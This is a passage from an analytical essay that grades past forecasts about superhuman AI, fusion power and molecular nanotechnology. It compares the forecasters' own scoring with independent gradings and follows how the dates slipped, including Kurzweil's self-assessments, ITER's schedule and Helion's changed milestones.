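Vinge presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, according to a reprint titled *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). The abstract began, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." That forecast expired in March 2023. He was more careful in the body of the essay, where he wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

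Vinge correctly predicted that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, although few people would have expected it to. His prediction that it would arrive by 2030 is still open. The abstract is harder to score because it predicted only that the "means" to create it would exist by 2023. If somebody builds a superhuman intelligence in 2029 using methods known in 2023, a defender could argue that Vinge had been right. But nobody in 2023 knew how to build one, so on a plain reading the abstract was wrong.

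An author who predicts a window is also committed to changing the odds as the years pass without the event. Suppose "surprised" meant a 10% chance on each side of the window, with the other 80% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years will have passed, leaving about 12 percentage points inside the window and 10 after it. Without other evidence, the chance of meeting the 2030 deadline will have dropped from 90% to about 55%, so an author would need such evidence to repeat the same window with the same confidence.

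In 2007, two years into the window, Vinge gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does Not Happen?", though he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He died in March 2024, before the window closed.

### How Kurzweil graded himself

Ray Kurzweil has made far more dated forecasts than the others. He invented a reading machine for the blind and one of the first scanners able to read any typeface, and became known as a futurist through his books. His best-known dates are 2029, when he expects an AI to be able to do everything a person can, and 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He bases these dates on his claim that the price and performance of information technology improve exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

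Unlike Simon's failed prediction, one of Kurzweil's early predictions came true. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. But most of the argument about his record concerns *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, calculated in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that this count made Kurzweil right 94% of the time.

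That October, Kurzweil (2010) published a full report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he now counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He graded 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure many people have repeated. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gives the example of Peter Diamandis, who had founded the training institute Singularity University with Kurzweil.

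Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported a very different score. Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly. The table compares these gradings with a later one he ran on the predictions for 2019.

| Grader | Predictions for | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
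| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Differences in counting may explain some of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and those of the nine volunteers. Small delays do not explain it, because Armstrong told the volunteers to count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. When predictions depend on one another, a grader who counts them separately records several failures where one who groups them records only one. Splitting a prediction can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional.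 One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for the second half.

### Where the meanings changed

Individual predictions show how the two sides reached such different totals. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people commonly carried computers in their shirt and jacket pockets, and illustrated the point with a travel jacket that had 18 pockets. He asked readers not to limit "personal computer" to what shops sold under that name, which is reasonable, since a smartphone is a computer. But he also reinterpreted "embedded", because a phone carried in a pocket is not built into the jacket.

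Kurzweil also predicted that translating telephones would be "commonly used for many language pairs". He graded this essentially correct. His main evidence was a group of new smartphone apps, including a Spanish–English translator released in October 2009, whose makers added other languages the following year. He argued that he had written "commonly used", not "ubiquitous", though he allowed that one could argue about how common the technology was. He was treating "commonly used" as something close to "on sale", and he nearly dropped the condition of "many language pairs".

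Kurzweil conceded more about his dictation prediction, but he still graded it too generously. The book said that people would create most text by speaking to software, which would be far more accurate than human transcribers. He admitted that dictation did not account for the majority of text, yet he graded the prediction partially correct and pointed to a dictation app that had become popular in December 2009. The only part that had plainly come true was that people would still use keyboards. The prediction set a clear threshold, a majority of text, and dictation was nowhere near it.

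Kurzweil has the stronger argument about eyeglasses. He defended his forecast of displays built into glasses by pointing out that some existed, and Rennie criticised that defence in IEEE Spectrum. But the book said only that such displays "are also used", so a few working products were enough. It is harder to answer Rennie's more general complaint that Kurzweil insists on his exact words when they help him, but accuses critics of "myopic interpretations" when they hold him to words that don't.

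Some of the disagreement was about how widely technologies had spread. Kurzweil claimed in January 2010 that many if not most new semiconductors were three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits on top of one another. Rennie cited a market survey that expected such chips to have only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. A forecaster who wrongly believes that a technology has already spread will, in good faith, give himself too high a grade.

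Kurzweil was right that Anissimov's list suffered from selection bias, because seven doubtful predictions chosen from more than a hundred cannot give a success rate. Armstrong's exercise avoided this problem by covering the whole set, but its graders had other weaknesses. They knew whose predictions they were judging, and most of them probably came from the readers of LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI. They also may not have known about the newest products. One commenter suggested testing this by showing them Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many grades they changed. That would have been a good way to separate errors of fact from disputes over meaning.

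Even a perfect grading would not show how hard the predictions were to make. Armstrong thought a success rate of 30% was well above chance for statements this specific, and he called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody had calculated the success rate expected by chance, or asked other people in 1999 to forecast the same things. Rennie also pointed out that some of Kurzweil's successes were less original than they looked. Kurzweil had won praise for foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for daily tasks, but by 1987 the French already had almost three million terminals, which they used to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers.

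### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the chapter on 2019. He divided it into 105 statements, and 34 of the 46 volunteers returned grades. Each received the statements in random order and judged whether they were true in 2019, ignoring anything the COVID-19 pandemic had changed. They made 3,078 judgements in total. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020) gives the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

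The graders agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and called them all false. Kurzweil had expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and people to be able to touch one another convincingly at a distance. The statement with the best average grade, that the human underclass would still be an issue, required little knowledge of technology. The statement with the second-best grade was more impressive. It predicted that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically their every move.

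Two of the failed predictions were that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Within months, the 2020 pandemic made both true for a while. A grader working a year later without Armstrong's instruction might have counted them as near misses, but they would have been poor evidence for Kurzweil's method, since he had expected better technology to cause the change and had not predicted a pandemic.

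Despite the result, Armstrong thanked Kurzweil for having "the guts and the courtesy" to write down his predictions with dates, and suspected that most people's forecasts from 1999 would have done much worse. That is plausible, but it remains a guess without a comparable set of forecasts by someone else.

### Is he right but a decade late?

Kurzweil's main reply to his critics is that he specified his predictions by decade, so a delay of a year or two hardly matters, and that his opponents had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. His favourite example is a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct.

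The question is reasonable to ask about Kapor if he really believed that the test was centuries away, but it doesn't excuse Kurzweil's forecast, because Kurzweil chose the date himself. The argument about decades is also limited, because the book had separate chapters for 2009 and 2019. A development that arrived around 2019 belonged in the 2019 chapter, but Kurzweil had put it in the one for 2009.

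Some readers have argued more boldly that Kurzweil is simply ten years early, because his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. The 2009 predictions fit both explanations, because he made them in 1999 and doubling a ten-year wait also adds ten years. His predictions for 2019 should come true around 2029 if he is ten years early, but around 2039 if everything takes twice as long. Human-level AI, which he predicted for 2029, would arrive in 2039 under the first explanation and 2059 under the second.

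There are good reasons to doubt both. Most of Kurzweil's predictions, such as that a product will exist, stay true once they come true, so his score will rise with time even if his model is wrong. His errors were also more uneven than a uniform delay would produce. A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noticed that many of the software predictions, including speech recognition and live translation, had come true in the previous few years, while carbon nanotube chips were still far off.

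It is also unsafe to add ten years to Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI. When Rennie wrote in 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers were objecting that the date was highly unrealistic and that nobody had any idea how to build such a machine. But the 2026 Metaculus forecast for general AI centred on a date less than two years after Kurzweil's, so even if he was badly wrong about earrings, he may turn out to have been nearly right about human-level AI.

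### Yudkowsky's disowned dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for "seed AI transcendence", in which an AI improves itself beyond human ability. He expected "nanowar", a war fought with molecular machines of the kind proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, before 2015. About two years later, the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, expected its own AI to surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It called this only a guess and said the timing depended heavily on funding. None of these events happened by the predicted dates.

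Yudkowsky withdrew his early predictions rather than reinterpret them. On his website, he declared everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete". Elsewhere he told readers to treat his writing from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". He seems to have done this well before 2015, without waiting for the nanotechnology date to fail. But because he withdrew everything at once, readers can't tell from the withdrawal which beliefs were mistaken or what caused the mistakes.

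Yudkowsky was more specific in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which has an imaginary conversation about "a certain teenaged futurist" and quotes the 1999 dates. He credits his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", whereas a more dignified forecaster might have used a wide range of years to hide the error. He also argues that it is unfair to expect probability distributions from 1999, when almost nobody attached them to such forecasts. This is only a partial excuse, since Good had in 1959 given both odds and a range for his thinking machine.

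People disagree about whether the old dates should still count against Yudkowsky. Some of his defenders compare them to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, rejected the comparison because few teenagers conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then spend years working to prevent it. He also thought the early forecast was relevant because it so closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples, so they can't establish an overall success rate, but he seems right that the early forecast still counts. Yudkowsky may deserve credit for changing his mind, but the forecast remains part of his record, and it is more informative than most because he acted on it.

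Yudkowsky has since avoided giving dates, so his predictions, like those of the AI researchers of the 1970s, have become harder to prove wrong. In the 2021 essay he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", though he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

### Legg and 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has kept to almost the same date for at least fifteen years. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. The forecast was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mode was 2025 and its mean was 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and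 provisionally estimated it at 65%.

In 2011 Legg called his milestone "human-level". He now calls it minimal AGI, which he has explained as an artificial agent that can do the sorts of mental work people can typically do. Full AGI, in his terms, would cover everything human minds can do, including the achievements of exceptional people. "Human-level" could have meant either, so choosing the easier meaning made the forecast more precise and more likely to succeed. Making that choice before the deadline is far better than making it afterwards, but a judge in 2028 should still score the two versions separately. If a machine has ordinary human abilities by then but not exceptional ones, the 2026 forecast will be right, while the 2011 forecast will be right only if "human-level" is read as minimal AGI.

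Legg's confidence has changed much more than his date. If the 2011 curve starts at the end of that year, it gives a little over a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026. Updating that curve only on the fact that AGI had not arrived by then would give about a one-in-eight chance of arrival during 2027. Legg now says 65%. He could not have reached that figure from the old forecast alone, though the enormous improvement in AI since 2011 may well justify the difference.

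## How has fusion research answered its missed dates?

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg each set their own dates, whereas dates for fusion power have more often come from laboratories and governments, which published budgets alongside them. Readers can therefore check what funding a forecast was based on and whether the research received it.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius. Someone who says that fusion is twenty years away could mean any of three milestones, which may be decades apart. The first is a reaction that releases more energy than people put into the fuel. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, achieved this in December 2022, when about 2 megajoules of laser light produced about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, though the lasers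 had drawn some 300 megajoules from the grid. The second is a power plant that generates more electricity than the whole plant consumes, which no machine has yet done. The third is a commercial plant that can sell its electricity at a price people will pay.

### Bhabha's two decades

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that within two decades somebody would find a method of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", according to an anniversary booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008). Time's *The Atomic Future* called this a bold prophecy and gave the date as 1975.

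Bhabha's forecast failed. Physicists had produced small, controlled fusion reactions by 1975, which could arguably count as finding a method, but he had also said that when this happened the world's energy problem would "truly have been solved forever". Those reactions used far more energy than they released, so they did not solve it. Bhabha died in a plane crash in 1966 and never had to answer for the forecast.

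Other physicists had already given longer timescales at the second Geneva conference, in 1958. In his closing summary, John Cockcroft, who led Britain's atomic research, agreed with his colleague Peter Thonemann that it might well take ten years to get as much energy out as went in, and at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was feasible. The first ten years ended in 1968, more than half a century before the laser shot in California. The second estimate was only a minimum, so a longer wait doesn't contradict it.

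Cockcroft had recently learned to be careful. Early in 1958 he told reporters that he was "90 per cent certain" that a British machine called ZETA had produced a fusion reaction, and newspapers announced that Britain had made its own sun. Within months, the researchers found that most of the neutrons they had detected came from another process. That September, a deputy head of the IAEA wrote in an internal memorandum that industrial fusion was "very far away", if any existing line of research worked at all, and that all specialists already knew this. Bhabha's date was therefore not the specialists' consensus, at least by 1958, and critics who treat it as one exaggerate the field's failure.

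### A date for every budget

In December 1975, as Bhabha's deadline passed, the American fusion official Robert Hirsch started work on a new plan. The result was *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the US Department of Energy. Because others would decide their funding, the planners wrote five versions of the programme, called Logics. Each had its own date for a demonstration reactor, a plant that would generate electricity and lead directly to commercial ones.

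| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth, new projects only when funds allow | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

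The slower plan, Logic II, would have cost more in total than Logic IV, mainly because the government would have had to pay for staff and laboratories for more years.

The dates also depended on physics and engineering results, which ERDA listed as variables separate from funding. Its planners intended to assess the main type of machine, the doughnut-shaped tokamak, in 1979. Under Logic III, good results would move the reactor date from 1998 up to 1995, and disappointing ones would push it back to 2005. If the results were poor, the planners would reassess in 1982, and they gave no reactor date for that case.

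Congress provided much less money than the plan called for. For 1984, ERDA had budgeted $413 million under Logic II and $648 million under Logic III, in 1978 dollars. The programme received about $470 million that year, near its peak, but this was worth only roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars. For 1990, ERDA had budgeted $613 million or $746 million, and the programme received roughly $170 million, again in 1978 dollars. Congress had passed a law in 1980 that made a demonstration plant around 2000 a national goal, but it did not provide the money to match.

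Later American dates also depended on funding. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) presented a plan that required an immediate rise in funding to deliver a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. In its budget request for 1996, the U.S. Department of Energy warned that tight budgets might delay both goals and said that it was re-evaluating them. This was a fair way to revise a forecast, because the department repeated the old dates and named the condition that had failed, thirty years before the first deadline. The 2025 date has now passed without a demonstration plant.

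### Would the money have been enough?

The fusion planners stated their condition in advance, and the government plainly did not meet it. This gives them a much better defence than Simon, who said only afterwards that his chess forecast had assumed a larger effort. The 1998 date was never tested, so it counts as neither a failure nor a success. Events have tested only the plan's Logic I, under which "a practical fusion power system might never be built", and so far nobody has built one.

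The shortfall affected both finished and planned machines. In 1986 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California finished a fusion machine called MFTF-B, which had cost more than $370 million, and the government mothballed it without running any experiments. ERDA had also planned an engineering test reactor for the late 1980s to find out how materials and components would withstand fusion conditions, but the United States never built it.

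But some delays had little to do with money. The government did pay for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which ERDA expected to start in mid-1981, but it didn't start until December 1982. More seriously, experimenters in the early 1980s found that the harder they heated the plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens), the faster it lost its heat, so machines would have to be larger than many had hoped. The Princeton reactor was meant to produce almost as much fusion power as the heating put in, but at its best, in 1994, it produced only about a quarter as much. The National Ignition Facility is an even clearer case, because its builders got the laser they wanted, at a cost of about $3.5 billion. They planned that by the autumn of 2012 they would get more energy from the fuel than the laser delivered, but their computer simulations had been too optimistic,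 and they needed ten more years.

Two other problems are still unsolved. Fast neutrons from the reaction damage the machine around it, and a plant will have to breed its own tritium, because tritium barely exists in nature and half of any stock decays in about twelve years. In Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says the industry has yet to tackle such problems seriously. Engineers still know so little about them partly because they lack the test reactor, but nobody can tell how long the solutions would have taken once it was running.

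ERDA estimated that Americans did about a third of the world's fusion work, and no other country built a demonstration reactor either. Other governments also lost interest when oil became cheap again, so this doesn't refute the funding defence, but Congress alone can't explain a worldwide delay. The funding shortfall is enough to explain why there was no American reactor in 1998, but it doesn't show that there would have been one if Congress had paid. The planners' own pessimistic date, 2005, was probably too early as well.

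### ITER's moving schedule

ITER is a tokamak under construction in the south of France. It should produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating puts into its fuel, though it will not generate electricity. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in November 2006. The table tracks two milestones: first operation, and the start of experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that a power plant would use.

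| Schedule set | First operation | Deuterium–tritium fuel | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 2016 | – | Original schedule |
| 2008 | 2018 | – | A review found that the design needed changes |
| 2010 | November 2019 | 2027 | Unfinished design and rising costs |
| 2011–12 | November 2020 | 2027 | The 2011 earthquake damaged facilities in Japan; late components |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | New managers rebuilt the schedule from the bottom up and found the old one unrealistic |
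| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | The pandemic, defective parts, questions from the French nuclear regulator |

Between 2006 and 2024, ITER's planned date of first operation slipped by eighteen years, or about one year for every year that passed, so it was still ten years away in 2024, as it had been in 2006.

Comparing ITER's 2025 and 2034 dates is somewhat unfair to the project because the milestone changed. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test, while 2034 is the planned start of research with a more complete machine. The planned start of deuterium-tritium operation is a better measure because its meaning has stayed the same. Between 2010 and 2024, it moved from 2027 to 2039, a slip of about 0.86 years per year. Since 2016 it has slipped more slowly, by about 0.5 years per year.

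Lack of money is a weaker excuse for ITER than for the American plan, because ITER's members kept paying as the cost rose by billions of euros. But they had agreed to make most of the parts themselves and ship them to France, so sections of a single vessel came from factories on different continents and had to fit together almost perfectly. Several did not fit, and welders and inspectors had to repair them after delivery. An outside review in 2013 also sharply criticised the project's management.

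Assembly has gone better under the 2024 schedule. In July, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers had installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported that the seventh followed in late November and that the last two were due in spring or the second quarter of 2027. This is good evidence that the 2024 schedule is more realistic than earlier ones, although the reactor will need seven more years of work after the last section is installed before it first operates.

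### Why a shorter wait can still mean a later date

An old joke says that fusion is always thirty years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested it by collecting 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how long fusion would take and fitting separate curves for demonstration and commercial plants. They concluded that scientists now expect fusion in 17.8 years, down from 28.3 years two decades earlier, though the wait three decades earlier was only 19.3 years. These figures appear to come from the curve for demonstration plants. If the decades are counted back from 2023, the expected date moved from about 2012 in 1993 to about 2031 in 2003 and about 2041 in 2023.

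| Year | Expected wait | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

If forecasters keep to the same date, the wait should shrink by one year every year. Between 2003 and 2023 it shrank by 10.5 years in twenty, so the expected date still moved almost a decade later. The date implied in 1993 had already passed without a plant. On these figures, scientists did worst between 1993 and 2013, when the date slipped by more than 28 years in twenty. After 2013 it stopped moving. That is real stability, but it says nothing yet about whether 2041 is right. (Someone who repeats "twenty years away" for decades need not be inconsistent, because the chance of success in any one year might stay the same.)

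Takeda and colleagues admit that they could not design a systematic search and may have missed relevant publications. They also acknowledge that statements of this kind often reflect bias and opinion instead of scientific assessment. The straight-line trends they tried first were not statistically significant. The curves they tried next were significant but explained less than half of the variation.

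The way the researchers coded the publications causes bigger problems. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke, because they assumed that anyone who quoted it shared its sentiment. They recorded one writer's complaint that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a forecast of 50 years, and did the same with a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. They also counted a date for the first burning plasma, a physics experiment, as a date for a demonstration plant. One of the shortest waits, eight years, came from a report that most companies did not expect fusion to power any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest", which is a minimum rather than an estimate. Since several recent entries rest on company announcements, some of the fall after 2013 may reflect optimistic sales promises entering the sample. The researchers suspect that private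 firms both contributed to the new confidence and benefited from it, but say that their data can't settle the matter.

### What the private companies promised

In October 2014 the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced that a small team was designing a fusion reactor that would fit on a truck. The team's leader, Thomas McGuire, expected a prototype within five years and a usable reactor within ten. When the first date passed in 2019, the team was still running small experiments. The company ended the project around 2021, so no team was left to answer for the second date when it passed in 2024.

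Helion Energy, a company in Washington State that fires two rings of plasma into each other and compresses them, has been giving target dates for more than a decade.

| Statement | Milestone | Date | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | A reactor that breaks even | 2017 | Missed |
| November 2021 | Its prototype, Polaris, demonstrates net electricity | 2024 | Missed, and no longer the stated goal |
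| July 2025 | Polaris generates electricity from fusion | Late 2025 | Missed, but still the goal |
| 2023 | A power plant, Orion, supplies Microsoft | 2028 | Open, with full power now expected in 2029 or later |

The first date comes from the start-up funder Y Combinator's announcement of a $1.5 million investment, made together with another investor. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, could reasonably say that this was too little to build a fusion reactor. He can't give that reason for the second date, which Helion (2021) set when announcing that it had raised $500 million to finish Polaris. The funding condition was met, and the forecast still failed. Four years later, S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025) reported that a spokesperson still described the company as on track to generate electricity within months.

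Helion then changed the milestone. On its web page *Converting fusion energy into electricity*, the company acknowledges that it used "net electricity" in 2021, but says the term did not fit its commercial aims and was less clear than it had intended. Polaris now has only to convert some fusion energy into electricity. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, pointed out that the industry commonly uses "net electricity" to mean generating more than the reactor consumes. The new goal is much easier. Helion deserves some credit for leaving the old wording visible, but it does not mention in its explanation that 2024 had passed. If the term was unclear, Helion should have defined it rather than dropped it.

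The promise to Microsoft is changing in a similar way. In December 2025 Helion's website still said that Orion would produce electricity by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after an initial period. During 2026 the company changed this to say that the plant would "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining initial operations. At a conference that summer its public affairs director said the plant would "in no universe" reach full operation in 2028. She said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028, but Neuhauser could not establish whether this includes supplying any electricity. Anyone scoring the forecast should use the wording from 2023 to 2025, when the company plainly meant electricity.

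Some physicists doubt that more time will help. John Slough, whose research gave rise to Helion, told Scientific American that driving the plasmas together so fast makes them unstable and destroys the magnetic field that holds them. Kirtley replied that Slough was using outdated models and that the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. Outsiders have trouble judging who is right because Helion publishes little data on its plasma's performance. If Slough is right, setting later dates would not correct Helion's forecasts.

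Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has slipped less than ITER. Its plan depended on a new type of superconducting magnet, strong enough to allow a tokamak much smaller than ITER. The company allowed about three years to develop the magnet and tested one successfully in September 2021, on schedule. Its tokamak, SPARC, was due to be running in 2025. At the start of 2026 the company was installing the first of SPARC's eighteen main magnets and expected to switch the machine on in 2027. SPARC's date has therefore slipped two years in about eight, or three months for every year that passed, compared with about twelve months for ITER's first operation.

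SPARC is an experiment and will not supply electricity. The company plans to open its first power plant, in Virginia, in the early 2030s. SPARC is meant to release more fusion energy than its heating puts in, which could take months or years after the machine first runs. If it starts in 2027 without reaching that goal, the company will have met its revised date for switching on, but the energy gain, which is the more important milestone, will still be late.

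## What became of the dates for molecular nanotechnology?

Molecular nanotechnology began with a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), and most of its dates came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote it, and a few small organisations. Fusion, by contrast, has had laboratories and official schedules since the 1950s. Drexler proposed "assemblers", programmable molecular machines that could build almost any structure from simpler chemical building blocks. Assemblers would also copy themselves, so goods would eventually cost little more than dirt and sunlight. Drexler expected them to lead to machines that repair human cells and reverse ageing, and also to new weapons.

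### How the machines were supposed to work

Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules and let random motion bring them together. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece. In one of his proposed reactions, the tool brings in a reactive carbon group, which bonds to the workpiece while two other bonds still hold it to the tool. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of those two bonds and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

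In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a factory that would fit on a desk. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986, compares the factory's size to a microwave oven's. Conveyors would carry molecules to computer-controlled arms, which would join them into small parts, and larger arms would assemble these into bigger ones. Drexler argued that a moving part a million times smaller could work a million times faster, so each kilogram of machinery would produce a million times as much.

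Most of what people now call nanotechnology is materials science. The official American definition covers work on matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which includes stain-resistant coatings and fine powders that factories make in bulk without positioning single molecules. Drexler popularised the word, but according to MIT Technology Review, the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining.

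### The dates that Drexler gave

Drexler disliked giving dates. In *Engines of Creation* he called them "mere guesses", though he thought a guess was better than a question mark. He wrote that early cell repair machines would likely arrive "within several decades". He also guessed that machines able to revive people preserved after death would take three to ten decades to develop, which means between 2016 and 2086, counting from 1986. In *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a 1991 book chapter on the Foresight Institute's website, he and two co-authors answered the question of when nanotechnology will arrive with "No one knows." They explained that the laws of physics can show how a molecular machine would behave, but not how long people will take to build one.

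The following year, at a Senate hearing, Al Gore asked Drexler what he would expect by 2010 if the field received the kind of support biotechnology had. Drexler called this one of the hardest questions to answer, but said he commonly told people that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. In 1993 he told Wired that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015, a passage kept in Elon University's collection of old predictions.

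Drexler gave two more dates in 1994 and called both conservative. He advised people counting on the benefits to plan on twenty years, and people worried that a competitor would develop the technology first to plan on ten. This was sensible advice, because the first group would be hurt if the technology arrived later than planned, and the second if it arrived sooner. Only the twenty-year figure can be scored as a forecast, since it implies that Drexler thought the technology would probably exist by 2014.

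In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle thought an assembler could plausibly be built in one to two decades, and reported that most estimates ranged from one to four decades. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil named 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to arrive.

| Year | Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | Drexler | Machines that can revive preserved patients | 2016 to 2086 | Open |
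| 1992 | Drexler | Major, large-scale applications | 2007 "would not be surprising" | Not reached |
| 1993 | Drexler | Devices of molecular size | Around 2015 | Not reached in industry |
| 1994 | Drexler | Molecular nanotechnology | 2014, for people counting on it | Not reached |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | An assembler | 2014 to 2024 "plausible" | Not reached |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Advanced nanotechnology | 2025 as the most likely year | Not reached |

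None of these forecasters claimed to be certain, so no single miss is damning. But the misses all fall on the same side, and only the 1986 guess extends far enough to remain open. (Yudkowsky's forecast of a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 failed in the same direction.)

### Dates that other people gave him

Later writers have made Drexler's 1986 forecast sound more definite than it was. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) says that Drexler predicted assemblers in thirty years, but does not quote the passage. The closest match in Drexler's chapters on medicine is "three to ten decades" for reviving patients, which is a different milestone, and thirty years is only the short end of that range. Since Drexler thought assemblers would have to come first, a reader could infer that he expected them within thirty years. MIT Technology Review put his forecast at "a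 few decades". Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it came out, put it at under fifty years and agreed with it.

According to a second-hand account, Drexler was one of seven futurists who made thirty-year predictions in 1995, and he expected full assemblers, revived patients and uploaded minds by 2026. If the account is accurate, these bolder predictions would count against him much more than anything in the table, but anyone scoring them should find the original first.

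### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

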